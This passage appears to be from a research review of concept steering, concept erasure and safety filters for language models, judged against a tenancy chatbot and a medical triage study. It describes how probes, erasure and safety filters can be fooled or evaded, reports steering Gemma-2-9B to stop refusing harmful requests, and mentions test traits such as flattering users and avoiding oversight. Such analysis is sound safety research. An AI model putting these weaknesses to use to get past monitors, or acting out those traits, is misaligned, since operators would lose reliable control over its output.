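A concept may encode information that its label doesn't describe, a fault known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes hidden information about gender. Deleting such a concept is still mathematically exact, but it also removes information that the operator did not intend to remove. Leakage arises because training rewards the model for predicting tokens, and any useful information in a concept's activation helps with that, whether or not it matches the label. To discourage leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels during part of training. It did this at every step at first, at half the steps later in the first stage, and at none by the end of the second stage.

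The closest thing to a check on leakage is a measure of label alignment. A judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's label matches the tokens that its vector raises most. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 after the second stage. A 4 means that the tokens mostly fit, with minor noise, and a 3 means that a significant number are off topic. The mask described above works through these same tokens, so for a typical concept it will also suppress some unrelated words.

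The opposite fault, where labels miss part of a concept, matters more to the lettings site, because tenancy advice can then depend on parts of the model with a different label or none. The labelling model was given only positive examples and could assign only a set number of concepts to each passage. On held-out text, a judge rated the relevance of its labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Madsen and colleagues also accept that some concepts in a library of this size will overlap. A reply about a deposit might therefore draw on concepts for contracts or consumer rights, and deleting "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" would leave those in place.

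Nine annotators looked at the words most characteristic of 100 concepts, without seeing the labels, and found a clearly recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and an incoherent one in 17%. Annotators also rated names for 34 of the concepts, and scored the automatic labels higher than ones other people had written, by 3.98 to 3.50 out of 5. So the names are mostly good descriptions of the word lists. But suppression relies on each concept capturing everything a lawyer would count as its subject, and these tests don't show that.

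The subject can also remain in the unlabelled concepts. Training penalises overlap between them and the labelled ones, but the penalty detects only linear relationships. In the "court" example, the 1.0 from unlabelled concepts might be mostly tenancy law that the labels failed to capture. An operator who looked only at the named concepts would see the tenancy term go to zero and would not know that any tenancy law was left.

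The concept module leaves a further gap because it comes after the last layer, so deleting a concept there changes the scores but not the processing that produced them. For every token of the reply, the layers still use the tenant's message about a landlord keeping a deposit, along with the reply so far. If the model chooses "court" once, it continues from "You can take him to court", and the next words may depend little on the tenancy concept. Even if it chooses "task" instead, the sentence can continue "in a letter that gives him fourteen days to pay". The edit would have worked as specified at each step, but the tenant would still have received legal advice. Negative injection acts on the layers themselves, but without the exact arithmetic of a deletion.

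### Training the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues found that a model built from concepts did not respond to steering without further work. They tested the model at the end of its first training stage, after 1.2 trillion tokens. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens under each of three conditions. A judge model rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The last row of the table gives results on the same benchmark after mid-training, which added 150 billion tokens.

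| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First stage, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was much worse, and prompting did better overall. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any strength, with k_c staying near zero when K_c was added to the hidden states. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to training, which never included injected concepts. By their own validity condition, the model therefore did not yet qualify for this kind of edit. The architecture helps explain the failure, because the network that computes k_c from the hidden state has separate weights from K_c, the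 vector that the concept contributes to the output. Training had not made that network respond to K_c when it was added from outside.

During mid-training, Guide Labs therefore ran four short phases in which it injected concepts into the model. These phases used about 400 million tokens of text, with labels on individual tokens to mark where each concept ought to appear. Two extra losses trained the model to respond to an injection and express the concept in its output. The respond loss is −log k_c, where k_c is the concept's activation, averaged over the injected positions. It is 2.3 when the activation is 0.1 and about 0.1 when the activation is 0.9, so training pushes the activation towards 1. For the express loss, the developers list the tokens that are unusually frequent in passages about each concept. The loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to those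 tokens. Raising this total from 5% to 50% cuts the loss from 3.0 to 0.7. Guide Labs kept the ordinary training loss on throughout to keep the text fluent.

Two shorter runs of 10 billion tokens compared training with and without these phases. Adding them raised the steered model's concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and its quality score from 0.989 to 1.139, so most of the benefit was in quality. General ability hardly changed. Ordinary further training had already raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208, which somewhat weakens the case that special steering training made the concepts appear. However, these are single runs, and the averages don't show what happened to the third of concepts that had failed to activate.

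It is unknown whether steering now outscores prompting in Steerling-8B. After the full mid-training run, steering scored 1.148, close to the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score comes from the earlier model, and Madsen and colleagues do not report a new one. A new score would probably be higher, because mid-training raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 17 percentage points, and a more capable model is likely to make better use of a description in its prompt. Both versions were also base models, not trained to follow instructions, which puts prompting at a disadvantage.

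At least one steered continuation in seven left the concept out or was barely readable, which the average scores don't show. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each continuation and averaged the results, which gave 0.963. Because every rating is 0, 1 or 2, this figure is consistent with the two average scores only if between 14% and 52% of the continuations scored zero for either concept or quality.

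An earlier set of scores is not comparable with these. In February 2026, Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, 2,000 continuations in all, and reported a concept score of 0.783, a quality score of 1.371 and a harmonic mean of 0.997. The later 1.148 is not evidence of progress, because the concepts and prompts differed and the model released that February had already completed the same 1.35 trillion tokens of training as the mid-trained version. Unsteered text scored 1.633 for quality in Nguyen's test and 1.108 in the later one, and although the later figure comes from the less-trained model, a gap that wide suggests a different set-up. Nguyen's steered text also scored lower for concept and higher for quality than the later text, as one would expect from a weaker injection. None of these scores can be compared with the AxBench results for ordinary models either. Madsen and colleagues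 based their protocol on that benchmark, but they scored open-ended continuations on two ratings, whereas AxBench scored answers to instructions on three.

### The chat version

A lettings site would use the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B, for which there is the least evidence. Guide Labs left the respond and express losses out of this last stage of training, and Madsen and colleagues report no steering score after it. They report that concept contribution rose slightly to 0.893 and label alignment to 3.81. The measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, for which lower is better, rose from 1.546 to 2.863. They call this a decrease, but also acknowledge that the two sets now share more information. They suggest that concepts may behave differently in a dialogue, where a question and its answer can be about different things. If an operator wants to remove a subject,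 more overlap makes it more likely that an unlabelled concept will keep supplying it.

The operator would also have to accept a less capable model. Over six benchmarks, the instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6%, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B and 51.7% for OLMo 2 7B. Much of that gap may come from less training rather than from the concepts, since the comparable models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models that Guide Labs trained to test this, adding the concept module reduced performance modestly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

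Every steering score here measures how well an edit introduces a concept. As Madsen and colleagues describe them, the steering phases also trained the model only to express an injected concept, never to avoid one, so the model was not trained for negative injection. They illustrate suppression with the publishing example but do not score it. Nguyen demonstrates it on a single prompt about a tenant whose landlord is refusing to return a deposit, which is also the lettings site's problem. Without the edit, the model wrote about legal action, attorneys and mediation, and the edit was meant to stop it from mentioning the subject at all. A separate safety test, in which attack success fell from 80% to 29%, counted harmful answers rather than how often a named subject stayed out of the text.

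## What can be proved about a steered model?

A proof can cover every message a tenant might type, including those nobody has tested. For example, the exact split of a logit in Steerling-8B holds for all inputs because it follows from the rules of addition. Researchers have also proved results about edits to ordinary models, often with methods from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps aircraft and heating systems close to a target. Each of these proofs concerns a quantity that a program can calculate, such as a probe's score for a hidden state. No formula defines whether a reply contains legal advice, so a proof's usefulness to the lettings site depends on how closely the calculated quantity tracks the meaning of the text.

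### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Adding a fixed direction also moves hidden states that needed no correction. In *LiSeCo* (Linear Semantic Control), Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) instead calculate how far to move each state. They reserve the word "control" for methods that enforce a stated limit with a formal guarantee.

The limit applies to the score from a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights w to give w·h. Suppose a high score indicates tenancy law and the operator sets the limit at c. The states with w·h ≤ c form the allowed region. The software leaves h unchanged unless it is outside this region, in which case it adds the shortest edit θ that brings h inside.

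Any edit has a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The right-angled part makes the edit longer without changing the score, so the shortest edit must be some multiple of w, say aw. The new score should equal the limit, which means that w·h + a|w|² = c, where |w| is the length of w. Solving for a gives

θ = ((c − w·h) / |w|²) w

If w = (3, 4), the limit is 5 and the hidden state is h = (3, 2), then the score is 3×3 + 4×2 = 17, which is 12 too high. Since |w|² = 25, the edit adds −12/25 = −0.48 times w, or (−1.44, −1.92). The new state is (1.56, 0.08), and its score is 4.68 + 0.32 = 5. When w has length one and the limit is zero, the formula is the same as the projection described earlier, except that it changes only states with a positive score.

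Cheng and Amo Alonso also allow a lower limit, so the same formula can raise a concept's score. They apply it at each layer in turn, from about the eighth onwards. Finding the smallest combined edit would require accounting for how each layer transforms the edits before it, and that problem has no closed formula, so they solve each layer separately. The combined edit may be larger than necessary, but the limit still holds at each layer because the software measures the score there after the earlier edits have taken effect.

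The proof requires only a probe with at least one non-zero weight, access to the hidden states and accurate arithmetic. It gives an edit-level guarantee that the probe's score will be within the limit at every edited layer, whatever the tenant types and however the layers work.

In practice the operator states the limit as a probability. A logistic probe converts its score w·h into a number between 0 and 1, using 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), and training pushes this number towards the probability that the text is, say, toxic. Limiting the probability to p means limiting the score to c = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a limit of 1% means a score of at most −4.6.

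The 1% limit applies to the probe's estimate for a single hidden state, and it holds every time. It doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of replies will be toxic. The probe's estimate would match the share of toxic replies if, among edited states that the probe scores at 1%, one in a hundred led to toxic text. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their probes on unedited text, so even a probe that is well calibrated on such text might not be well calibrated on edited states.

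If the probe scores harmful text within the limit, the text goes through unchanged. The toxicity probes reached about 90% accuracy on held-out comments, of which roughly half were toxic. With equal halves, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 20%, so a probe could be missing anything from none of the toxic comments to a fifth of them. Accuracy figures normally assume a cut-off of 50%, but Cheng and Amo Alonso used a limit of 0.5% in their main comparison. The lower limit catches more toxic text and also edits more harmless text. Harmful text escapes editing altogether only if the probes at all the edited layers miss it, but probes trained on the same labels are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, a tenancy probe trained on solicitors' letters might miss a message such as "my sister got hers back by writing to the scheme" at every layer.

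### Feedback through the layers

LiSeCo corrects each layer without accounting for how later layers will change the correction. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) accounts for these later effects by treating the layers as successive moments in time.

They start from a reference path, which is the average hidden state at each layer over examples of the wanted behaviour. Let d_k be the difference between the actual hidden state and the reference at layer k. Each layer transforms small differences in a nearly linear way, so

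d_{k+1} ≈ A_k d_k + u_k

Here u_k is the edit, and A_k is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each number leaving the layer changes with each number entering it. A standard technique from the 1960s, the linear-quadratic regulator, then finds the edits that minimise a weighted sum of the squared differences and the squared edits. The calculation begins at the last layer and works backwards, so that each correction allows for the layers still to come. It produces a feedback matrix K_k for each layer and the rule u_k = −K_k d_k. For steering, Skifstad and colleagues apply the feedback only to the concept:

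u_k = (β_k − v_k·h_k) K_k v_k

The target β_k is the desired amount of the concept at layer k, and v_k is the concept direction there. The further the hidden state is from the target, the larger the edit.

A simplified example, in which the difference is a single number, shows what can be proved about this feedback. Suppose each layer multiplies the difference by 1.2, the feedback subtracts 0.7 times the difference entering the layer, and the linear approximation is wrong by at most 0.1 per layer. Each layer then halves the difference and adds at most 0.1. Starting from 1, the difference is at most 0.6 after one layer, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and this bound approaches 0.2 as layers are added. Without feedback, the difference could reach about 2.1 after three layers.

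Skifstad and colleagues prove the equivalent result for full hidden states:

|d_k| ≤ |Φ_{k,1}| |d_1| + Σ |Φ_{k,i+1}| (|ε_i| + ½L_i|d_i|²), summed over the layers i before k

Φ_{k,j} is the product of the corrected matrices A − K from layer j up to layer k, and |Φ_{k,j}| is the largest factor by which that product can stretch a difference. The term ε_i appears because the reference path is an average that the model would not follow exactly by itself. L_i limits how sharply layer i curves away from its linear approximation. In the proof, each layer's output is written as the linear part plus an error, and each layer's equation is substituted into the next. The bound then follows because a sum of vectors is never longer than their combined lengths. The proof assumes that the layers are smooth and that L_i is valid near the reference path. The bound holds whether the corrected layers shrink or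 magnify differences, but it stays small only if they shrink them and may otherwise be too large to be useful.

Even with good feedback, some error usually remains, like the 0.2 in the example. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) proves a related result about steering in proportion to the error. The average error stays bounded, but when the disturbance from the layers is steady, the error settles at a level proportional to that disturbance. This kind of feedback therefore gives a weaker guarantee at each layer than LiSeCo, which meets its limit exactly, but the regulator accounts for how an edit will affect later layers.

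The bound also needs values for L_i, which nobody can compute directly from the weights of a large network. Skifstad and colleagues estimated them from the largest curvature they saw in sampled runs, then compared the bound with ten runs on Gemma-2-2B and found that it held at every layer. This is good evidence that the bound holds for prompts like the sampled ones, but an unusual prompt could have a larger L_i than any in the sample.

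A corollary turns the bound into a limit on the error in the concept's strength, but its proof assumes that the reference path already has the target strength. An operator who chooses a different strength has to add the discrepancy to the bound. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the steering rule in use, because it analyses feedback on the whole difference d_k, while the rule responds only to the part along v_k.

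The method may still work well. Skifstad and colleagues gave each model five sets of 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, and used a classifier to judge the continuations. The toxic share fell from 4.16% to 0.18% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B, lower than with any of the other methods they compared. On Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 5.64% to 1.12%. The theorem doesn't predict these test results about text, or explain why roughly nine times as much toxic text remained on the largest model as on Llama-3-8B.

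### Removing what a linear classifier can read

An engineer can also try to remove the information that a score depends on, instead of holding the score below a limit. *LEACE* (2023, short for "least-squares concept erasure") gives a formula for this. The engineer fits it on labelled texts and can then apply it to new, unlabelled ones. After the edit, no linear predictor can predict the concept from the hidden state better than one that always gives the same answer.

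*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition behind this result, that the edited hidden state must have zero covariance with the concept label. According to *Representation Surgery* (2024), this is equivalent to the edited hidden states having the same average whether or not the concept is present.

If the average hidden state is the same in both groups, no linear predictor can do better than a constant answer under the usual penalties for wrong predictions, such as squared error. A linear predictor gives each text the score w·h + b, so its average score is also the same in both groups. These penalties are convex, which means that the penalty for an average score is never more than the average penalty for the separate scores. Replacing every score with the common average therefore can't increase the total penalty in either group.

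Many edits equalise the averages, including subtracting the projection onto the difference-of-means direction. Among affine edits, which multiply the hidden state by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector, LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states.

Suppose the two groups' averages differ by (1, 1), and over all texts the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated. Projection and LEACE both move each state along (1, 1), but they calculate the distance differently. Projection weights the two numbers equally, so random variation in the second causes large, unnecessary movements, and the average squared change is at least 5. LEACE gives the second number a ninth of the weight of the first, and its average squared change is 1.8.

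Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ordinary projection is identical to the least disruptive erasure when the hidden states have an average of zero and a variance of one in every direction. A language model's hidden states need not satisfy this condition. They also extend the approach from erasing a concept to switching it for another. The simplest switch subtracts the projection twice, h′ = h − 2(h·v)v, so a state containing 3 units of the concept ends up with −3. Their general formula for switching reverses the covariance instead of removing it, again with the smallest average change.

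That result assumes that every text belongs either to the concept or to its opposite, and that the operator wants to swap the two. The lettings site would want to turn legal advice into referrals to an advice centre, but not the reverse. MidSteer is a more general method that allows such one-way changes. In all these results, an "optimal" edit changes the hidden states as little as possible while meeting a condition on covariance. It does not necessarily give the best replies.

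Erasure, like projection, does nothing to make the chatbot decline a question, a limit that *Representation Surgery* also notes. If erasure removed the information that a question was about tenancy law, the chatbot might answer it as a general question about money.

### What a nonlinear network can still recover

Hidden states can have equal averages and still differ in ways that reveal the concept. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the hidden state is always 0 for texts that aren't about tenancy. For tenancy texts, it is 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest, so it also averages 0. The averages match, so the guarantee holds, but the rule "tenancy if the number isn't zero" still identifies every text correctly. That rule is nonlinear, but so are the layers after the edit, so they could learn to use it and might already do so. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*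 (2026) describes the same limitation of linear erasure, which protects only against linear methods of recovery, so nonlinear probes can still find the concept.

Even a linear score can retain some information. Ranking the texts in this example by score puts a randomly chosen tenancy text above a randomly chosen other text 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't rule this out because it covers average penalties, not rankings. AxBench measured detection by ranking, so a concept could pass the LEACE condition and still score above chance on that measure.

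The choice of token can reveal an erased concept even when the edit is made at the end of the network, where no nonlinear layers remain. Call the number x, and suppose three tokens have logits of 2x, −2x and 0.5. With greedy sampling, the model chooses the first token when x is 1, the second when x is −3 and the third when x is 0. The third token therefore appears only in non-tenancy texts and the other two only in tenancy texts, so the token reveals the concept perfectly even though every logit is linear in x. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that predictions among three or more classes can leak a concept in this way. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, using linear scores like these.

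Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to remove the nonlinear information as well. They do this gradually and measure how much useful information disappears along with the concept. They find a trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping useful information, but it is milder in more capable models, which keep different kinds of information better separated.

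Complete erasure might not be desirable for the lettings site. The chatbot has to recognise a tenancy question to decline it, and it could not do that if its hidden states held no trace of the subject. The erasure also has to be fitted to a finite set of labelled texts, so the averages match exactly only on those texts. How closely they match on new texts depends on how much the new texts resemble the labelled ones.

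### Keeping generation inside a safe region

A single linear probe puts one flat boundary between allowed and forbidden states. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) combines several boundaries into a safety polytope, a region with many flat sides. A small trained network g first converts the hidden state into features, and the state counts as safe only if it satisfies every one of K conditions:

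φ_k·g(h) ≤ ξ_k, for k = 1, …, K

Training on labelled examples sets the lists φ_k and the limits ξ_k. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), the training aims to make each unsafe example break at least one condition by a clear margin and each safe example satisfy them all. One boundary might end up covering court procedure and another eviction. During generation, the software moves unsafe states back inside the boundaries.

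Unlike a single probe, a polytope can represent several kinds of unwanted text at once. But any guarantee that a state lies inside the safe region has the same weakness as LiSeCo's guarantee, because the region is learned from examples. If the training data contained no informal advice from a sister, such advice may fall inside the safe region.

Arrangements like this are examples of what control engineers call a safety filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a safety filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, a fallback policy and a rule for switching to the fallback. On the lettings site, the fallback could be a reply that gives an advice centre's telephone number.

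A control-barrier filter keeps a system safe by slowing it down as it approaches the edge of the safe region. It uses a function b that is positive inside the region and negative outside. In the simplest version, the filter permits a step only if b keeps at least a fixed fraction of its current value, say half. If b starts at 1, it is at least 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three, so it never becomes negative. The proof repeats this argument for every step. It assumes that the system starts inside the region and that a permitted step always exists.

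*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the idea to language models by using safety classifiers for hidden states as the barrier functions. The paper states that its guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. For the lettings site, meeting that condition is the hard part, because a barrier that captured legal advice perfectly would already be a perfect detector of it.

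In the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, the system stays safe but keeps getting closer to the boundary, where a small error could push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* and propose a filter that keeps a fixed margin from the boundary. They prove that the margin holds if the system starts far enough from the boundary and the model and classifier meet conditions that ensure a suitable edit exists. So far they have illustrated the filter with simulations on a small transformer. The margin protects against small errors in the value of b, but not if harmful text scores as comfortably safe.

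Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, seek a guarantee about whole responses. They treat writing as a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices that earn rewards and must respect a constraint. They add a safety state, which tracks how much of the allowed penalty remains as the response grows. For example, if a response is allowed a total penalty of 10 and its tokens have added 8 so far, the rest may add no more than 2.

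"Almost surely" means with probability one, and Ji and colleagues describe their method as producing safe responses "with a probability approaching one". An almost-sure limit on a reply's harm score is stricter than a limit on the average score. With an average limit of 10, nine replies could score 0 and a tenth could score 100. An almost-sure limit of 10 would exclude the tenth reply.

However, the proof applies to a solution of the decision process, while the program they tested, InferenceGuard, is a practical implementation of it. No exact formula gives the amount of legal advice in a reply, so in practice a trained model would have to estimate this cost. If that model assigns zero cost to a piece of advice, the reply stays within its budget and satisfies the guarantee. Of these results, this is the closest to a guarantee about the text, because it covers the whole response, but it limits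 only the cost that the model estimates.

The software can mask a token by removing it from the choices before sampling, which makes its probability exactly zero and requires no trained judge. If the software does this at every step and some other token is always available, the model cannot produce the masked token in any reply, even to an adversary or in a long conversation, so there is no failure rate to estimate.

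But different tokens can produce the same word. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "eviction" with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and a model can also spell the word from fragments. To ban the word itself, the software has to check the text that the tokens form, and this check can be exact too.

A mask, like any list of forbidden words, cannot ban an idea. It even makes synonyms more likely, because removing one token raises the probability of the others. If "court" had a 40% chance and "tribunal" 15%, banning "court" raises "tribunal" to 25%.

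### From the internal score to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso prove one result that connects a hidden state to the text. It requires that, for every possible hidden state, the probe's score equal the score of the finished text that the rest of the model would produce from that state. Both scores then allow the same hidden states, so controlling the probe's score also controls the text's score.

The proof is correct, but it assumes nearly everything one would want to prove. A linear probe would have to predict exactly what many nonlinear layers will do, on states that never occurred in training. Some concepts may not even have a linear representation. The remaining layers also produce probabilities for only one token at a time, whereas a reply contains many tokens, each sampled at random. Cheng and Amo Alonso call the assumptions strong and say they rarely hold in practice.

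LiSeCo's formula gives the smallest change that alters a linear probe's verdict, which is also the smallest change needed to fool the probe. The edit changes only the component along w. It will change the subject of the text if the later layers depend on w for that subject, but if they get it from elsewhere, only the probe's score will change.

Their experiments on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters suggest that the truth lies between these cases. The edited hidden states scored within the chosen limits on the probes, as the theorem requires. Tighter limits steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative text, but even extreme limits did not eliminate it. Switching the output from English to Spanish worked much better, at least for prompts like those in the training data.

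The researchers then tried the language switch on other kinds of English text. The table shows the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the output was Spanish.

| Type of prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
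| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The same mathematical guarantee applies to every cell of this table. On unfamiliar text, Llama and Mistral kept most of the effect, but Gemma lost much of it and often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The probe was trained to separate English from Spanish, not Spanish from Portuguese, so a hidden state leading to Portuguese could satisfy it. A tenancy probe trained on legal advice and small talk could similarly miss advice in an unfamiliar style.

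Cheng and Amo Alonso also noticed that steering worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted quality. With English prompts, the output sometimes took several tokens to switch to Spanish. They conclude that the method is better at preventing a quality from appearing than at removing it. This limitation matters for the lettings site, where the important conversations begin with a tenant describing a legal problem.

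Skifstad and colleagues found a different mismatch when they used their controller to stop models from refusing harmful requests. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B refused all 104 test prompts. With steering, a search for refusal phrases found none, but only 14% of the replies were harmful. In most cases the model neither refused nor did what the prompt asked. When they edited every token position instead of only the last, the harmful share rose to 77%. They suggest that the model has related but separate representations of not refusing and complying.

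The lettings site could have the same problem in reverse, where the tenancy score is held at its limit but the reply still contains legal advice. None of these proofs rules this out. To find out how often it happens, someone has to collect replies to the kinds of message tenants send and judge what the replies mean.

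## Why does the same edit work on one input and fail on another?

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran such a test in medical triage, which means picking out patients who need urgent care. They steered two language models and checked whether the replies recommended action when doctors thought it necessary. None of the researchers lists a tie to Guide Labs, whose tests supply most of the other evidence on Steerling-8B.

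### Correcting missed hazards

The study used 400 short case descriptions. A doctor wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. The other 200 came from real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these contained a hazard. Three doctors decided the right answer for each case. The models had to identify any hazard and recommend what to do, in free text. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

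Without steering, Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, detected 65. Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses and counted how many correct detections each edit lost. The Steerling-8B rows below cover only the cases that a doctor wrote.

| Model and edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
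| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to high values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse-autoencoder features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

For Steerling-8B, the researchers overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. It made little difference whether they set the activations to zero or to the high end of the values seen in successful detections, or whether the concepts were related to hazards at all. The comparison with random concepts gave a p-value of 0.84, which means that if the choice of concepts didn't matter, a difference at least this large would occur 84% of the time.

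The results of editing random concepts look much like those of drawing a new reply. After that edit, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected. The two rates would be equal if the second reply were independent of the first. Basu and colleagues sampled the unsteered replies at random and don't report how often a reply changes when the model is run again without the edit, so the edit may have done little more than cause a different reply to be sampled.

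Across the 400 cases, 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. The chosen hazard concepts averaged 0.053 in the cases the model detected and 0.051 in those it missed. This small difference may explain why the same edit worked on some inputs and failed on others, since these concepts hardly distinguished the two groups.

This is good evidence against overwriting activations in Steerling-8B to correct triage, but much weaker evidence against steering that model in general. Basu and colleagues cite the release of the base model and gave it a task meant for an instruction-following model. Unsteered, it flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so there was very little medical judgement for an edit to correct. The edit also acts only after the last layer, unlike the injections in Guide Labs' benchmark.

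The paper describes the 33,732 concepts as medical and drawn from a curated atlas, but that number matches Guide Labs' general library, which includes tenancy law. A general library may have no concept specific enough to distinguish, say, a dangerous dose from a routine one.

The sparse autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, with 16,384 features, on about 63,000 hidden states from the same cases. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and clamped the top 20, but no verdict changed, even at double strength. Later layers may have compensated for the edit, as they suggest, or the 20 features may have had little effect because about 1,455 were active at each token. A software fault that stopped the edit from taking effect would give the same result. It would also explain why clamping random features changed no verdict, even though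 replacing a hidden state with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually disturbs the text a little.

The best result came from a difference of means. The researchers took Qwen's average hidden state over the hazards it had detected, subtracted the average over those it had missed, and added the resulting "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23. At strength 10, this raised detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. The direction seemed to matter once the edit was strong enough. At strength 5, it gained ten detections overall, while a random direction lost six. The study's fourth method, which the researchers call activation patching, added the same kind of direction one layer earlier and gave a similar result, with 16 misses corrected and 5 detections lost.

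The test is biased in this vector's favour in two ways. The researchers calculated the vector from the same cases they then tried to correct. They also report corrections and losses only for the hazardous cases, so an edit that made the model tell every patient to call a doctor would have received a perfect score.

Keyword scoring is another problem, because Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the keyword list. A refined list raised its unsteered detections from 65 to 105, so Qwen had probably given suitable advice for roughly 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards, but in words the original list lacked. Basu and colleagues reply that the fault affects steered and unsteered answers equally. Even so, some of the 19 corrections could be changes only in wording, such as from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

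### What the hidden states contain

Basu and colleagues conclude more broadly that models encode far more information than they act on. A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. AUROC, the detection measure from AxBench, is here the chance that a hazardous case scores higher than a harmless one.

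The study subtracts the model's 45.1% detection rate from this figure and reports a gap of 53 percentage points. But the first number measures how well pairs are ranked, while the second is the share of hazards caught. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and the model's replies were right in 70% when scored with the original keyword list.

Some of the probe's success may come from detecting writing style and word choice rather than danger. A doctor wrote half the cases, and that half contained 132 of the 144 hazards. A classifier that identified that half by style alone and labelled everything in it hazardous would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer tested, where the model has done little processing, so much of the information probably came from the choice of words.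 The probe had also been trained on the doctors' verdicts on other cases, while Qwen had only an instruction.

Some gap probably remains after these allowances, which is unsurprising because a probe finds whatever correlates with its labels, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for every hazardous case and 0 for every harmless one, but the later layers multiply it by zero. A probe could read the hazard perfectly from that number, yet changing it would not change any reply. The linear probe in AxBench, which detected concepts well but steered them badly, fits this account.

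A vector may also steer a concept without matching the feature that appears to represent it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse-autoencoder features and looked for the concept's own feature among the 20 largest. It appeared at most 0.4% of the time across four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, no better than chance. Poor feature labels could explain part of this, since Jørgensen and Hansen found that automatic labels often misdescribe what a feature does. Still, a vector's success at steering is poor evidence about how the model represents the concept.

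The lettings site could use a tenancy probe without steering the model. Basu and colleagues suggest something similar for triage, where a probe could flag doubtful cases for a person to review. For this, the probe has to detect the subject, but its direction doesn't need to control the reply.

### Inputs that respond the wrong way

In the triage study, an edit helped in one case and did harm in the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern in simpler conditions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, such as flattering the user or wanting to avoid oversight. For each trait, they built a difference-of-means direction and added it at the last token, just before the model chose an answer.

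Their measure starts from the logit of the answer that shows the trait, minus the logit of the other answer. They recorded this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. If the difference rises from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the edit pushes the model away from the trait it is meant to promote.

Slopes varied widely between questions about the same trait. For several traits, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, but the average effect could still be positive, so an operator who looked only at the average would have no reason to suspect this.

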